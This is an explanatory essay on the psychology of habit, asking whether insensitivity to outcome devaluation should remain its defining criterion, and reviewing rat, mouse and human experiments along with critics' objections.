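# Should insensitivity to outcomes remain the defining criterion of habit?

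## Habit, goal-directed action and the question of definition

In psychology, a habit is roughly an action that a person or animal has repeated so often in the same circumstances that the circumstances alone can trigger it. Psychologists contrast habits with goal-directed actions, which depend on knowing what the action leads to and wanting that result at the time. Since the 1980s, experimenters have mostly distinguished the two by removing the value of an action's outcome and seeing whether the action continues. If it does, they count it as a habit. Critics object that this defines habit only by what it is not, and they propose other definitions.

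The test comes from work with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, an experimenter makes the pellets less appealing to the rat, either by letting it eat them until it wants no more or by making it sick after it eats them, usually with an injection of lithium chloride. The experimenter then puts the rat back in the box with the lever.

Suppose the rat now presses much less than a rat that still likes the pellets. It has never pressed the lever and got a disgusting pellet, so it cannot have learned to press less from the results of pressing. It must have combined its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its knowledge that pellets are now disgusting. These correspond to the two conditions for goal-directed action that de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) give in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. The animal knows that the action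 produces the outcome, and it can judge the outcome by its present needs and let that judgement decide whether to act.

If the rat instead presses as much as ever, the natural interpretation is that the food no longer affects the pressing, and that the box and the lever are enough to trigger it. But a rat that still wanted the pellets would also keep pressing, and so might one that was confused.

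Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran an early, controlled version of this experiment. Their rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food without having to press. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the others to the free food. In the test, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less. A general loss of appetite cannot explain this, because every rat had acquired an aversion to one of the foods, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats' pressing therefore depended on whether the food they were averse to was the one the lever had produced.

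### What the rat may have learned

Psychologists call spoiling the food "outcome devaluation." They then test the rat in extinction, meaning that the lever no longer produces anything. If spoiled pellets kept arriving, the rat would learn from them that pressing now produces bad food, and a decline in pressing would no longer show what it knew before the test. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that even rats with very long training quickly press less once the devalued food follows the press, so their persistence appears only in extinction.

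Experimenters can also use contingency degradation, which leaves the food as attractive as ever but breaks its dependence on the lever, for example by dropping pellets into the box whether or not the rat presses. A rat that keeps track of what its pressing brings should slow down, since the food comes anyway, while a rat that presses because the lever is there should keep pressing as before. On the usual definition, as Balleine and Dezfouli give it, a goal-directed action has to respond both to a change in the outcome's value and to a change in its causal link to the action.

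The standard explanation of these results relies on two kinds of learned association, which *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) describes. A response-outcome (R-O) association links pressing with pellets, so the rat's current feelings about pellets can affect its pressing. A stimulus-response (S-R) association links the box and lever with pressing. The pellets helped to build this association during training, but it contains no representation of them, so spoiling them doesn't weaken it.

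Rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but they tend to keep pressing for it after overtraining, which is training continued long after they have learned to press. To explain this change, many psychologists adopted a dual-system framework, in which a goal-directed process and a habitual process jointly control action, and repetition shifts the balance towards habit.

Devaluation results are seldom all or nothing. The lecture notes *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, discuss a rat that presses less after devaluation but does not stop. The decline is hard to explain if the pressing is a habit, and the Continued pressing is hard to explain if it is goal-directed. According to the notes, both processes are at work in the same action, so it is a mistake to classify whole actions as either habitual or goal-directed.

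Researchers who use reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from reward, make a similar distinction between model-based and model-free control. In model-based control, the rat uses what it knows about the box to work out that pressing leads to pellets and pellets to nausea. In model-free control, it relies on a stored value for pressing in this place, built up from past rewards. Because the rat fell ill somewhere else, with no lever to press, that value is as high as before and the rat keeps pressing. Some authors treat model-free control and habit as the same thing. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, see a similarity but also a difference, which is that a model-free learner stores how much reward an action has brought, while an S-R association links a cue to a response without storing any value.

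### Four definitions and a drive to work

The rat experiments suggest one definition of habit, and the literature contains at least three serious rivals to it. In one sentence each:

- Outcome insensitivity: a habit is an action that continues at about the same rate although its outcome has lost its value or no longer depends on it.
- Cue-triggered response: a habit is a response that a familiar cue evokes directly, as a result of past repetition, without any need for a current goal.
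- Automaticity: a habit is an action that, after much repetition, has features such as being fast, efficient, unintended, unconscious or hard to stop.
- Chunked sequence: a habit is a series of actions that the agent selects and runs as one unit, without evaluating the outcome of each step.

Different definitions of habit often cover the same cases. For example, a woman who drives to her office every weekday sets out one free Saturday to visit a friend. The route starts along the same road, and when she begins thinking about something else, she turns off towards the office. Romdenh-Romluc, in *Force of Habit*, describes a nearly identical case of a cyclist on the way to a picnic. Most psychologists would call the driver's turn a habit, but they could give quite different reasons: getting to the office has no value to her that day, the familiar junction seems to have triggered the turn, she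 did not intend it, and it is part of a sequence of movements she has made hundreds of times.

Suppose a colleague of hers drives the same road just as often and just as absent-mindedly, but goes straight on at the junction without any trouble on a free Saturday. Whether his weekday turn is a habit depends on the definition. If habits are insensitive to outcomes, it is not, because he stops making the turn as soon as he has no reason to go to the office. If habits are automatic actions, it very likely is, because on a Tuesday he turns without a thought and may not remember it afterwards. It may also be a habit in the chunked sense: his decision to go to work sets off the whole drive as a single sequence, which he never starts on Saturday. Observing his driving can't settle whether the turn is a cue-triggered response. The junction may still have prompted him to turn on Saturday, and he followed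 his other plans instead, or it may not have prompted him at all.

The drive is also hard to classify because it combines different kinds of behaviour. According to Du (2022), taking the same route from home to work each morning is a habit in modern usage, while driving the car is a skill. A person can also decide deliberately to do something and then do it automatically. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, give the example of a person who consciously chooses to take a shower and then soaks and lathers without attention, or who steps in out of habit and washes with care. They would call the behaviour habitual in either case. On that view, the colleague's weekday drive can be both intended and habitual.

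Even the woman's wrong turn is open to argument. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a similar slip, in which a professor walks to an entrance he knows is closed. They attribute the slip to familiar cues along his route. The psychologists they are answering hold that all action serves some goal, and that he was still acting on a leftover goal of using the old entrance. The two sides disagree about what caused the slip, and many psychologists use the word "habit" to identify that cause.

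### The behaviour or its cause

Some of the confusion comes from using "habit" for both a process and the behaviour it produces. Gardner and colleagues list four uses of the word in psychology: the behaviour itself, the automatic way it arises, a tendency to act, and the learned association between cue and behaviour. They would keep "habit" for the process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, and call the resulting action "habitual behaviour".

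If a habit is a piece of behaviour, someone who feels the pull to check a buzzing phone but leaves it alone has shown no habit on that occasion. If a habit is the process behind the behaviour, the habit was present but a stronger impulse overrode it. The same applies to the driver who feels drawn towards the turn but passes the junction. Psychologists also cannot use habit to explain behaviour if they define it as the behaviour itself. Defining it as a tendency does not help much either, as Gardner and colleagues observe, because this predicts that people who tend to act will tend to act.

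Ordinary speakers mostly use "habit" to mean the behaviour itself. Brown, Hagger and Hamilton (2024), in *A qualitative investigation of individuals’ lay representations of habit*, asked 158 people without training in psychology to complete the phrase "a habit is...". Repetition or regularity came up in 122 answers. Seventy-four people called a habit a behaviour or an action, and only 14 described it as something internal, such as a tendency or an impulse. This was a convenience sample, largely female and better educated than the general population, so the exact proportions should not carry much weight, but the gap is wide. Automaticity came up more often than one might expect, with 85 mentions. Nineteen people said that habits are difficult to stop, which was the closest any answer came to the experimenters' criterion of insensitivity to outcomes.

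None of this shows that the experimenters are wrong, since sciences often give everyday words a more precise meaning. But a finding about habit in the laboratory sense, such as that some group of patients relies on it more than other people do, may not apply to what those patients would call their habits.

### What a criterion is for

People who argue about the criterion of habit may be arguing about what a habit is, how to detect one, or what explains it. In other sciences, these questions are easy to separate. Litmus paper that turns red is good evidence of an acid, but a chemist can't tell from the color alone what an acid is or why it turns the paper red.

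If outcome insensitivity defines habit, the overtrained rat's pressing is a habit whatever mechanism produces it, and the colleague's weekday turn is not a habit, however mindless it may be. Insensitivity can also be used as a diagnostic test, in which case it is evidence of something else, usually an S-R association. This evidence can mislead, because a rat that still likes its pellets after an attempt to devalue them will keep pressing even if it is acting toward a goal. Insensitivity cannot explain habit, because it is what the S-R association is meant to explain.

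In practice, researchers conflate the definition of habit, the test for it and the explanation of it. Turner and Balleine describe how the different responses to devaluation and degradation came to define the two kinds of action while also being used to identify them. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, finds a similar confusion in definitions that mention S-R associations, which build one explanation of habits into the meaning of the word. The distinction matters because a test that gives wrong results needs better controls or a second test alongside it, whereas a definition that picks out the wrong actions has to be replaced, however good the experiments are.

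The question became pressing when psychologists tried the rat procedure on people. In five experiments, de Wit and colleagues failed to make people's responses less sensitive to devaluation through longer training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, also found no difference between one day of training and three. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits*, call the failures consistent, although *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* presents a method that worked. Hardly anyone concludes that people lack habits. Either the experiments did not produce habits, or the test did not detect them, and defining habit by the test rules out the second possibility in advance.

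## Habit as insensitivity to outcomes: the criterion and the case for it

Before 1981, experimenters who devalued a rat's food found that the rat kept pressing the lever for it. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, cite three such experiments between 1974 and 1980. In the last of them, Adams trained rats with sucrose pellets for five days and then made them averse to the pellets. In extinction, when pressing no longer produced pellets, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets, according to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*.

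These results fit an old theory of learning, associated with Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull, in which reward merely strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman and others held that animals act because they expect a particular result. The two sides had argued for decades without an experiment that could decide between them. The rats in Adams and Dickinson (1981) did press less for a food that now disgusted them, which showed that Tolman was right about at least some lever pressing. But it was unclear why the earlier rats had behaved so differently.

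### How much training it takes

The rats in the 1981 study had earned only 100 pellets, 50 for single presses and 50 for an average of nine presses each. Adams (1982) therefore compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, and made half of each group averse to the pellets. In the extinction test, the averse rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than their controls, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When Adams let the lever deliver pellets again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less, which showed that the aversion had also taken hold in the rats with more training.

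Every press earned a pellet in this experiment, so the rats that earned more pellets had also pressed more. Adams separated the number of presses from the number of pellets in further experiments, which Nelson describes. The table gives approximate press counts calculated from the schedules.

| Training | Presses | Pellets earned | Pressed less after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press paid | 100 | 100 | Yes |
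| Every press paid | 500 | 500 | No |
| Mostly one press in nine paid, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly one press in nine paid, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Mostly one press in ten paid | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly one press in ten paid, many more sessions | 4,550 | 500 | No |
| Mostly one press in ten paid, plus hundreds of free pellets with the lever withdrawn | 550 | 100 | No |

Rats that made 500 presses in two days still responded to devaluation, so repetition alone does not produce insensitivity. The response to devaluation disappeared when the same training was spread over ten days. Surprisingly, the rats in the last row were also insensitive, although they had pressed no more than the sensitive rats two rows above them and had earned no more pellets by pressing. The difference was that they had eaten many extra pellets in the box when there was no lever to press. Nelson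 concludes that exposure to the reward is part of what makes pressing insensitive.

This fits badly with the ordinary idea that practice makes a habit. It also fits badly with the S-R explanation, since a pellet that arrives when there is no lever can hardly strengthen a link between the lever and pressing. By the outcome criterion, though, these rats pressed out of habit just as much as the rats with 4,550 presses, because the criterion concerns only whether pressing drops when the pellets lose their value.

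Dickinson (1985) called this property behavioural autonomy, meaning that an action no longer depends on the current value of its outcome. Perez and Dickinson still call it the cardinal feature of habitual behaviour.

### Ratio and interval schedules

The 1981 rats differed from their predecessors in their reward schedule as well as in their amount of training. The earlier experimenters had all used interval schedules, in which a pellet becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which each press has a fixed chance of delivering a pellet. Perez and Dickinson compare an interval schedule to a flower that refills with nectar some time after an animal empties it, and a ratio schedule to foraging in a patch that never runs out.

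Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared ratio and interval schedules directly. After preliminary training, their rats had two sessions on one of the schedules and earned 30 pellets in each. The schedules also differ in how likely a press is to earn a pellet and in the time between pellets. To control for these differences, the experimenters added a ratio group whose presses were as likely to earn a pellet as those of the interval rats, and an interval group whose pellets were spaced like those of the ratio rats. After devaluation, both ratio groups pressed less, but neither interval group did. An interval schedule can therefore make pressing insensitive to devaluation after quite modest training.

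Dickinson's explanation depends on how much a rat can gain by pressing faster. On a ratio schedule, the pellet rate is Y = nB, where B is the number of presses per minute and n is the chance that a press produces a pellet. If n is one in ten, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets 2 pellets a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times gets 4. On an interval schedule, pressing faster soon adds very little. Perez and Dickinson give a widely used formula, Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. With t at half a minute and a set to 1 for illustration, 20 presses a minute earn about 1.8 pellets and 40 earn about 1.9.

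Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a rat learns the response-outcome association to the extent that its rate of pressing and the rate of reward rise and fall together. On an interval schedule, the two rates hardly vary together. The same idea might explain why overtraining produces habit, since a practised rat presses at a steady rate and so has little variation to learn from. But Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, remarks that surprisingly few experimenters have tested whether this lack of variation creates habit as practice accumulates.

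Some good evidence supports Dickinson's account, on which a rat that switches between sources of reward keeps experiencing the connection between what it does and what it gets. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats on interval schedules with two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution. These rats stayed sensitive to devaluation, whereas rats that had one lever and got the other food free became insensitive. Interval schedules also reward pausing, because food is more likely to be ready the longer the rat waits, and this might have been the real cause of insensitivity. But both groups had the same reason to pause. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) likewise found no loss of sensitivity after extensive training when their rats had several responses and two rewards to learn about.

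Bouton's laboratory has found that insensitivity can also depend on how reliably the reward comes. In one experiment, rats could earn pellets on an interval schedule only while a 30-second tone was on. About half of the tones ended without a pellet. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less for a devalued pellet, although about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to make pressing insensitive when the lever works all the time. When rats earned at least one pellet in every tone, their pressing did become insensitive. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its reward is fully predictable. Both explanations could be partly right. In either case, "overtraining produces habit" is a rule of thumb with many exceptions, so an experimenter has to test for insensitivity instead of assuming it from the length of training.

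### Belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1990) put the criterion in terms that philosophers use for human action. We say that someone opens a fridge because they want milk and believe that opening the fridge is a way to get it. Heyes and Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action in the same way only if experiments show that it meets both conditions for goal-directed action. The belief criterion is that the action depends on the animal's knowledge of its effect, and the desire criterion is that it depends on the animal's current desire for that effect.

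Devaluation is the usual test of desire, and contingency degradation is a test of belief. Degradation results are hard to interpret because a rat that presses less when free pellets start dropping into the box may simply be busy eating. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) controlled for this by giving some rats free food of the kind the lever produced and others a different kind. Both groups had to spend time eating, but the rats given the lever's food pressed less. For them, pressing no longer affected which food they got or how much of it.

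Experimenters can also reverse the relation with an omission schedule, in which pressing postpones food that would otherwise come by itself. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 food pellets on each. The rats then received free sugar solution from time to time, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, while those with more training pressed both about equally.

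Habits can now be defined as actions that are not goal-directed. If a goal-directed action has to meet both criteria, then on the usual view an action that fails either one is a habit. A stricter definition would require a habit to fail both, but an action that met only one criterion would then be neither goal-directed nor habitual. Researchers seldom have to choose between these definitions, because most run only one of the tests. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, note that insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation are supposed to be the two hallmarks of habit, but that most work in the field relies on devaluation.

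Disgust with the pellets can slow a rat's pressing in extinction only if the rat knows that pressing brings them. Passing the devaluation test is therefore evidence of belief as well as desire. Failing it is less informative, because the rat may lack the knowledge or have it and not use it.

### From the press rate to the verdict

The reasoning that leads from an overtrained rat's pressing to the word "habit" has several steps:

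1. The rat no longer wants the pellets.
2. It has never experienced a disgusting pellet as the result of a press, and the lever produces nothing during the test.
3. If its pressing depended on knowing that the lever brings pellets and on wanting them now, it would press less than a rat that still likes pellets.
4. It presses about as much as that rat.
5. So its pressing does not depend on that knowledge and that desire together.
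6. An instrumental action that does not depend on them is a habit.

Experimenters check the first step separately, by offering the rat pellets to eat or by letting the lever deliver them again after the test. The second step depends on running the test in extinction. If the lever delivered pellets during the test, Nelson explains, even a rat with a pure S-R habit would slow down, because each nauseating pellet would punish the press before it.

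Steps 1 to 5 form an ordinary argument from a failed prediction. The last step is a definition, and most of the controversy is about it, because confusion or too small a sample could also produce the result in step 4.

Researchers often measure sensitivity with a devaluation index, the number of responses for the valued outcome minus the number for the devalued one. In an invented example, two rats each take two ten-minute extinction tests, one after eating their fill of the food they earned in training and one after eating their fill of another food. The first rat presses 120 times when its earned food is still valued and 40 times when it is devalued, so its index is 120 − 40 = 80. The second presses 120 times and 115 times, so its index is 5. The first rat is clearly sensitive to the outcome, and the second is nearly insensitive.

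A third invented rat presses slowly, 30 times for the valued food and 10 times for the devalued food. Its index is only 20, although it has cut its pressing by two thirds, just as the first rat did. Watson and colleagues recommend correcting for such differences in overall responding. One way is to divide the devalued presses by all presses in the two tests. The first and third rats then both score 0.25, and the second scores 0.49, where 0.5 would mean no sensitivity. Neither index works for a single rat in the usual poisoning experiment, because a rat that has acquired an aversion cannot easily be tested without it. Experimenters compare the averages of separate groups instead.

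The subtraction measures goal-directed control, and habit enters only as whatever still drives the animal when that control is gone. In Perez and Dickinson's model, the strength of a response is Ig + h, where g is the goal-directed part, h is the habitual part, and I is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 if it does not. The valued test gives g + h and the devalued test gives h, so the difference is g. The model then converts strength into a probability of pressing, which complicates the arithmetic but does not change what the subtraction measures.

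The 1983 experiment fits this picture rather well. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats slowed to about the same rate of pressing as the interval-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson infer that both groups had the same amount of habit and that the ratio-trained rats also had goal-directed pressing.

### The case for keeping it

The main strength of the outcome criterion is that it can distinguish animals whose behaviour looks the same. It tests whether behaviour depends on its goal, which speed, frequency and skill do not show. In the 1983 experiment, the ratio-trained rats pressed faster than the interval-trained rats, so judging habit by speed or frequency would have suggested that they had the stronger habit. But only the ratio-trained rats' pressing depended on the value of the food. Skilled behaviour can also depend on its goal. A concert pianist plays quickly and fluently after thousands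 of hours of practice, but does not go on stage and play after learning that the concert is cancelled.

If people do something because of what they expect from it, changing what they want or believe may change their behaviour, but information and persuasion are poor tools if they would do it regardless. A definition that picks out this difference is useful in practice, even if it departs from everyday speech.

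The criterion is also easy to apply to very different subjects, because it requires only a count of responses, not a questionnaire or an opinion about what an animal is conscious of. Experimenters have used it with rats, mice, monkeys and people. It also works with outcomes other than food. In one experiment by de Wit and colleagues, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. A student acting purely on goals should have ignored the warning signal for that wrist and kept responding to the signal for the other, just as a rat that is sensitive to outcomes responds less for a food that has lost its value and keeps responding for another that hasn't.

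Watson and colleagues also defend this tradition because its definition of habit is narrow and clear. Health psychologists often measure habit by asking people how automatic an action feels, and researchers on skill often measure how fast it is. Many of these measures have no clear threshold at which a goal-directed action becomes a habit. The outcome criterion provides one, since an action counts as a habit when devaluation makes no difference to it. An animal can be partly sensitive to devaluation, but complete insensitivity still gives researchers a fixed point from which to measure.

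Nelson complains that earlier studies of maze learning assumed that certain turns were S-R habits without ever testing them. The devaluation test has helped brain researchers a great deal by letting them check whether pressing is insensitive to devaluation and find out which brain regions the insensitivity depends on. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that made undamaged rats insensitive.

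Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) applied the criterion in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They wanted a way to follow individual brain cells while a habit forms, which requires keeping the mouse's head still under a microscope. Each mouse pressed a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. After preliminary training, some mice had two daily hour-long sessions on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and others had seven. On separate days, the experimenters let each mouse fill up on the flavour it had earned or on the other flavour. Each time, they then counted its presses in a ten-minute extinction test.

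The 27 mice behaved as expected from the rat experiments. Mice with two days of interval training pressed much less when the flavour they had earned was devalued, but mice overtrained for seven days showed no reliable difference. Manusky and colleagues then ran an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds but each press restarted the 20-second wait. Over an hour, the overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. They still pressed more the next day, when pressing had no effect.

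The most useful result for the definition is that the same training made mice fail both the devaluation test, which measures desire, and the omission test, which measures belief. The omission result is a little weaker because it compares the two groups' press counts, and mice with five more days of practice might press more in any situation. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum supports it, since this brought overtrained mice down to the level of the others in the omission test and also restored their sensitivity to devaluation. The effect of a training schedule also depends heavily on the details of the experiment. Two sessions on an interval schedule made the 1983 rats insensitive, but two days on one left these mice thoroughly goal-directed.

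### How far the insensitivity goes

"Insensitive to outcomes" is stronger than the experiments support. Adams's rats that had earned 500 pellets in training ignored the devaluation only until the lever delivered the disgusting pellets again. The S-R account predicts this, since bad results can weaken a habit just as good ones strengthen it. The overtrained rat fails to work out, before it has felt the consequences, that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

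This limits what the criterion can explain outside the laboratory. Some researchers treat drug addiction as a habit that is out of control. But many addicted people keep taking a drug after repeatedly experiencing the bad results. An overtrained rat that stops pressing after a few nauseating pellets is a poor model of this behavior. Explaining it would require something more than insensitivity in an extinction test, whether or not habit plays a part.

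Omission is a partial exception. Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice kept pressing for a full hour while it lost them drinks, so they had already experienced the result of pressing. A missing drink probably teaches an animal much less than a sickening one, and it is harder to connect with any particular press. So the persistence that the criterion identifies can end almost at once or last into the next day, depending on the action's results and how easily the animal can notice them.

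## Whether insensitivity is enough to show a habit

When an overtrained rat presses a lever as often for spoiled pellets as for good ones, experimenters take its failure to change as the sign of a habit. But rats and people can fail to change for other reasons. They may be confused, they may want something else that the experimenter did not devalue, or they may still want the devalued outcome. They may also have concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that this lever still delivers good food. Critics of the outcome criterion have investigated all of these possibilities, and have had more success with people than with rats.

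### Reading a habit from a missing difference

Suppose devaluation makes overtrained rats press 7 times a minute instead of 10, and individual rats typically differ from their group's average by about 5 presses a minute. An experimenter who compares eight averse rats with eight controls will miss this drop about four times in five, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting it four times in five would take about 45 rats in each group. Watson and colleagues note that animal experiments are often too small for their purpose. A small sample usually makes it harder to find what the researcher is looking for, but it makes habits easier to find if a habit is defined as the absence of a difference.

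The length of the test can also affect whether an experimenter finds insensitivity. All the rats eventually slow down in extinction, and the gap between averse rats and controls is often widest near the start, so counting presses over a long test may hide it. The same can happen with people. *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, by Buabang, Boddez and colleagues, reports that Schwabe and Wolf (2010) gave participants 75 test trials of each kind but found an effect only in the first 15. Longer tests do not always make subjects look less sensitive, since Watson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sensitivity to devaluation returned later in the test. They recommend plotting both response rates over time, so that readers can see how much the result depends on when the experimenter stopped counting.

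Even a real lack of difference between responding for valued and devalued outcomes need not indicate a habit. A rat may not have learned which action brings which food. It may also start trying things out when the lever stops working, which is close to the opposite of habit. Forgetting is more complicated. If a rat has forgotten that the lever brings pellets but presses it anyway, a defender of the criterion can reasonably call this a habit, because the pressing no longer depends on knowledge of its outcome. But if the rat has forgotten that the pellets made it ill, its pressing may still be goal-directed. Buabang and colleagues found in earlier work that people's dislike of a spoiled drink had faded by the time of the test, so their later experiment had participants taste it again three times during the wait.

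Defenders of the criterion have good answers to much of this, at least for rats. Moderately trained rats press less in the same test, so the test can detect sensitivity, and extra training should make rats less confused about the lever. But this comparison works only if the drop in pressing is reliably larger in moderately trained rats than in rats given extra training. A significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other do not establish that.

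The brain experiments provide a better answer. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) lists many interventions that make insensitive rats sensitive to outcomes again, including damage to the dorsolateral striatum and temporary inhibition of the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain. In these experiments, the evidence for habit is a difference between treated and untreated rats. A small sample doesn't explain that difference well, and neither does confusion, since brain damage is unlikely to make a rat less confused.

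### Acting for a different outcome

De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, say that a valid test of habit must be sensitive enough to detect goal-directed control and must target the outcomes that might control the behaviour. They compare these conditions to standards in research on learning without awareness. Devaluing an outcome the person was not pursuing cannot show that an action has no goal, just as asking people about the wrong thing cannot show that they learned something unconsciously.

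De Houwer and colleagues applied this to the fabulous fruit game, a computer task widely used in research on human habits. Players press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which earn points. The experimenter then announces that certain fruits no longer earn points, and counts continued pressing for them as habit. De Houwer and colleagues ran three experiments modelled on studies that de Wit's group published in 2007 and 2013, but changed the value of other outcomes. De Houwer later summarised the results: changing the value of points affected people's responses even when changing the value of the fruits did not.

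A player who wants points has no particular interest in a picture of a pear, and might remember that a key earns points without keeping track of which fruit it produces. That player would seem to act from habit when the pear lost its value. This objection is a serious problem for the fruit game, because the critics named a goal, changed its value and saw the behaviour change. It is weaker against the rat experiments. Moderately trained rats press less once the pellets disgust them, so if an overtrained rat presses for something other than pellets, it must have acquired that goal during the extra training.

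*The pull of the past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) raises the same question outside the laboratory. The experimenters gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn and a bottle of water each and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. The popcorn was either an hour old or a week old. Afterwards, the experimenters weighed what was left and measured habit by asking people how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. Another 60 people watched music videos in a meeting room.

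The table shows how much less people ate when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh, in percentage points of the box. The estimates are for people with weak, moderate and strong habits.

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | Drop in the cinema | Drop in the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box, with no statistically significant difference between stale and fresh popcorn. They did not like the stale popcorn any better than other people did. In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. Neal and colleagues conclude that the cinema triggered the eating and that the popcorn's taste had little effect on it.

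The null result in the cinema is not very precise. The estimated drop is 9.7 points with a standard error of 6.9, so a 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 23 points to a rise of about 4. A drop of 20 points, like that of the people with moderate habits, is compatible with the data. The difference in the effect of habit between the two rooms is stronger evidence, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.043).

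De Houwer suggests instead that regular popcorn eaters may feel a film is incomplete without popcorn, and put up with the taste for the sake of the experience. Their eating would then serve a goal that stale popcorn satisfies almost as well as fresh. This would also explain the result in the meeting room, where there was no film. Neal and colleagues' second experiment provides a little support for this idea. When people chose between descriptions of what they were doing, those with stronger habits more often chose abstract ones, such as "part of the movie experience", over concrete ones, such as chewing.

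But the main result of that experiment is difficult for De Houwer to explain. All 89 people sat in the cinema, and a handle on the box made some of them eat with their non-dominant hand. People with strong habits ate as much stale popcorn as fresh with their dominant hand, but less stale than fresh with their non-dominant hand, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.063). Switching hands should not make popcorn any less a part of going to the cinema. De Houwer could reply that it makes eating harder, and that a small pleasure may no longer be worth the effort. Neal and colleagues' explanation is that using the non-dominant hand interrupted an automatic movement.

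On either reading, the popcorn eaters do not neatly match the rats. Overtrained rats slow down once the lever delivers the disgusting food, but the people in the cinema tasted the stale popcorn with every mouthful and kept eating. Their habits were also not assigned at random, so frequent popcorn eaters may have differed from the others in what they wanted from an evening out. The result is good evidence that familiar surroundings affect how much people eat, but much weaker evidence that no goal was involved.

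### Outcomes that people still want

A person can also keep responding because the devaluation did not work. The dispute about this began with an experiment by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), who trained people to press keys for snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing. This seemed to match the behavior of overtrained rats, but three later studies, including one by de Wit and colleagues, did not reproduce the difference.

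Two of the research teams, led by Pool and Gera, then sorted their participants by how much each person's pressing had changed. Most people's pressing had changed little, even after a single day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds nothing. In Pool's data, the group as a whole pressed significantly less for the devalued snack, but only about a third of the people were sensitive to the devaluation. Watson and colleagues concluded from this that group averages may hide many habits.

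Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that people who kept pressing for snacks when full still wanted the snacks. Participants in such experiments receive the food at the end and don't have to eat it, so a person who is full can sensibly collect snacks for later. Others may press because they want to do well in the experiment or because they are bored. Smokers have likewise kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill, knowing that they would want one later.

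Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students pressed keys that sometimes produced a picture of a diamond or a gold bar, each of which added the same amount to their pay. One group completed 2 blocks of training in one day, and the other completed 12 blocks over three days. The students then read that there was a crisis and that one of the two outcomes would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found each outcome, then pressed the keys again in extinction. The researchers had already excluded 16 other students who could not match the pictures on the screen to the right outcomes, which removed one form of confusion.

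Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now cost them money. The experimenters had predicted a single goal-directed cluster but found two, one of 71 students whose pressing changed a great deal and one of 36 whose pressing changed less. Most of the 36 still changed in the right direction, and the average change among the 36 was about as large as among the sensitive people in the earlier studies. Longer training did not make apparent habits more common, since the larger, more sensitive cluster contained 56% of the students with one day of training and 77% of those with three.

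The students whose pressing changed least also tended to rate the loss-making outcome as less unpleasant. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much a student's pressing changed was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found corresponding correlations of 0.20 in Pool's earlier data and 0.28 in Gera's.

Their method also revealed a flaw in the sorting, which put some students in the "insensitive" cluster even though they never pressed for the loss-making outcome in the test. These students had pressed so little during training that even stopping altogether was a small change.

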